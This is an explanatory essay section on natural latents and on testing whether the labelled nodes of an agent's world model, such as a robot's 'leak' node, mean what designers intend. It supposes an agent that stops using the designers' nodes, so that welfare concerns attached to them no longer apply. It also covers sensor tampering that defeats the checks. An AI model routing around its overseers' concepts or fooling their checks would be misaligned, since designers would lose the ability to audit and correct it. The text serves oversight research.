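Good predictions do not guarantee that a translation exists. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that a person and a neural network could make nearly the same predictions about text or images using completely different internal concepts, although its author expects more overlap. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a hidden variable can be translated.

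They consider two models that agree on the probabilities of two observations, such as readings from different parts of a building. The conditions concern each model's hidden variable:

- **Mediation:** once one knows the variable, the two observations are independent.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine the variable.

If the agent's variable satisfies mediation and the person's satisfies redundancy, the agent's variable determines the person's. By redundancy, each of the two observations contains the value of the person's variable, so they share that information. The agent's variable must contain everything the observations share, because otherwise they would still be related once its value was known, and mediation rules that out.

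Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible agent. One agent could use the first observation as its hidden variable, because the two observations are independent once the first is known. Another agent could use the second observation for the same reason. The person's variable can be translated from both agents' models only if it is a function of each observation separately.

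Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no further information about a distant one. Two natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

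Few real variables satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors. If Λ is the agent's variable and Λ′ the person's, then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the person's variable once one knows the agent's variable. The mediation error, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, measures how far the observations are from being independent given Λ. The redundancy error, $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one observation.

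In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. One model uses the bias, and the other uses only the more common face. The table compares this example with the leak network, assuming that the agent's variable satisfies mediation exactly.

| Person's variable | Two observations | Uncertainty at the start | Redundancy error | Guaranteed limit after translation |
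|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common face | Two batches of 1,000 flips | 1 bit | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| Leak | One alarm and the floor | 0.47 bits | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Leak | Two groups of three alarms | 0.47 bits | 0.044 | 0.09 |

With one alarm and a floor, the guarantee is almost useless, because another agent could explain the connection between them with a variable that carries little information about leaks. With six alarms that fail independently, "leak" is much easier to translate. If the alarms share a power supply, the agent's variable also has to account for power cuts, or mediation fails.

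The theorem requires the two models to agree on their predictions, and according to a forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, its tolerance for small errors does not cover this requirement. A more serious problem, also raised in the discussion, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors cannot determine. In the vault example, if a picture can fool the camera, the video does not establish whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails just when the owner most needs a translation.

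Designers also need a way to find natural latents. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching a dataset for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. This condition is looser because it allows the hidden variable some randomness. The post claimed that whenever such a variable exists, a natural latent that is a fixed function of the observations also exists, but a step in its proof turned out to be invalid.

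In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof (*Redux*, 2026) that the total error of the fixed function is at most 1,771 times that of the random variable. He developed the proof with language models and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Commenters report that they have since reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell's experiments suggest that the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, designers who wanted a total error below 0.1 bits for the fixed function would need a random variable with a total error of about 0.001 bits, which is hard to confirm from a modest dataset.

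### A few large nodes or millions of small ones

Two AI safety researchers, Koen Holtman and Steven Byrnes, have argued over whether designers could label the world model of a highly capable agent. Holtman objects to the trend of learning the whole model from data. Engineers who build industrial robots still specify parts of the world model by hand. A causal graph makes it easy to combine hand specification with learning, because a programmer can write one node's table and let the agent learn another's.

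Byrnes doubts that this would work for an agent that has to invent concepts, enter new rooms and handle unfamiliar objects. Even if programmers supplied five million labelled nodes, the agent would add unlabelled nodes of its own. One might stand for a chess tactic it had just thought of, and another for a piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg. The agent could also stop using the programmers' nodes. If it developed a richer concept of an infinite series than the one it was given, it might reason with its own node instead.

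He is most concerned about a hand-written model of people. An agent that applied it too widely might weigh the welfare of teddy bears against that of humans. If the agent instead used its own nodes to understand people, as it would a complicated machine, it would no longer apply to them any concern for welfare that designers had attached to the hand-written model.

Holtman replies that he means a different kind of graph. In his planning work, a single node usually stands for a huge part of the present or future state of the world, and the details are inside learned functions. Designers can make safety changes to such a graph without being able to decode those functions.

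For the building robot, Holtman's graph might contain only "building tonight", "robot's action", "building tomorrow" and "reward". These labels are hard to get wrong, and designers could delete an arrow to stop the planner from taking some effect of its actions into account. But the false belief that alarms cause leaks would be inside the function that predicts tomorrow's building, where nobody could read it. Byrnes's objection does little to weaken Holtman's method as a way to control planning, but it applies fully to auditing the agent's detailed beliefs. Neither Holtman nor Byrnes offers experimental evidence about how such an agent's concepts would develop.

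### Testing a label

The most direct way to test a node's label is to change the real quantity it names and see whether the node's value changes too. Designers also need to change the things that usually accompany that quantity while holding the quantity itself fixed. Each column below shows how the "leak" node would respond if it stood for something different.

| Staged event | A pipe leak | A wet sensor | A pipe leak or rain | Water in the camera image |
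|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak that wets the sensor, out of the camera's view | On | On | On | Off |
| Water poured on the sensor | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Rain let in, away from the sensor and camera | Off | Off | On | Off |
| Recording of a leak played to the camera | Off | Off | Off | On |

Only a node that responds as in the first column is correctly labeled. If a tester staged only leaks in view of the camera, all four nodes would respond the same way.

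The node should also respond reliably. If it switches on in all 20 of 20 staged leaks, the central 95% range for its detection rate is 0.84 to 0.999, assuming a uniform prior, so it could still miss nearly one leak in six. Staged leaks may also be easier to detect than real ones. A designer who tests the node by opening a tap over a tray may not learn whether it detects water seeping slowly behind a wall.

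Designers can also test the node without changing anything in the building. They set "leak" to "yes" inside the robot's model and check whether the robot now predicts floor damage and plans to close the valve. If neither the prediction nor the plan changes, the robot may be relying on a node of its own, as Byrnes feared, even though the labelled node matches real leaks perfectly.

McDermott's advice suggests a simple way to check for wishful thinking by the designers. They can remove the label, show several plumbers a record of when the node switched on and what else was happening, and ask each plumber to name the node. If the plumbers suggest "damp", "rain" and "mopping", the designers should not be confident in the label "leak".

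Any of these results can go out of date. An agent that keeps learning may change what a node responds to, and replacing a sensor can change it immediately, so designers need to repeat the tests after such changes. To run the tests, they must be able to set the quantity or check it independently, which they can do for a pipe but not for a form of tampering that nobody has thought of.
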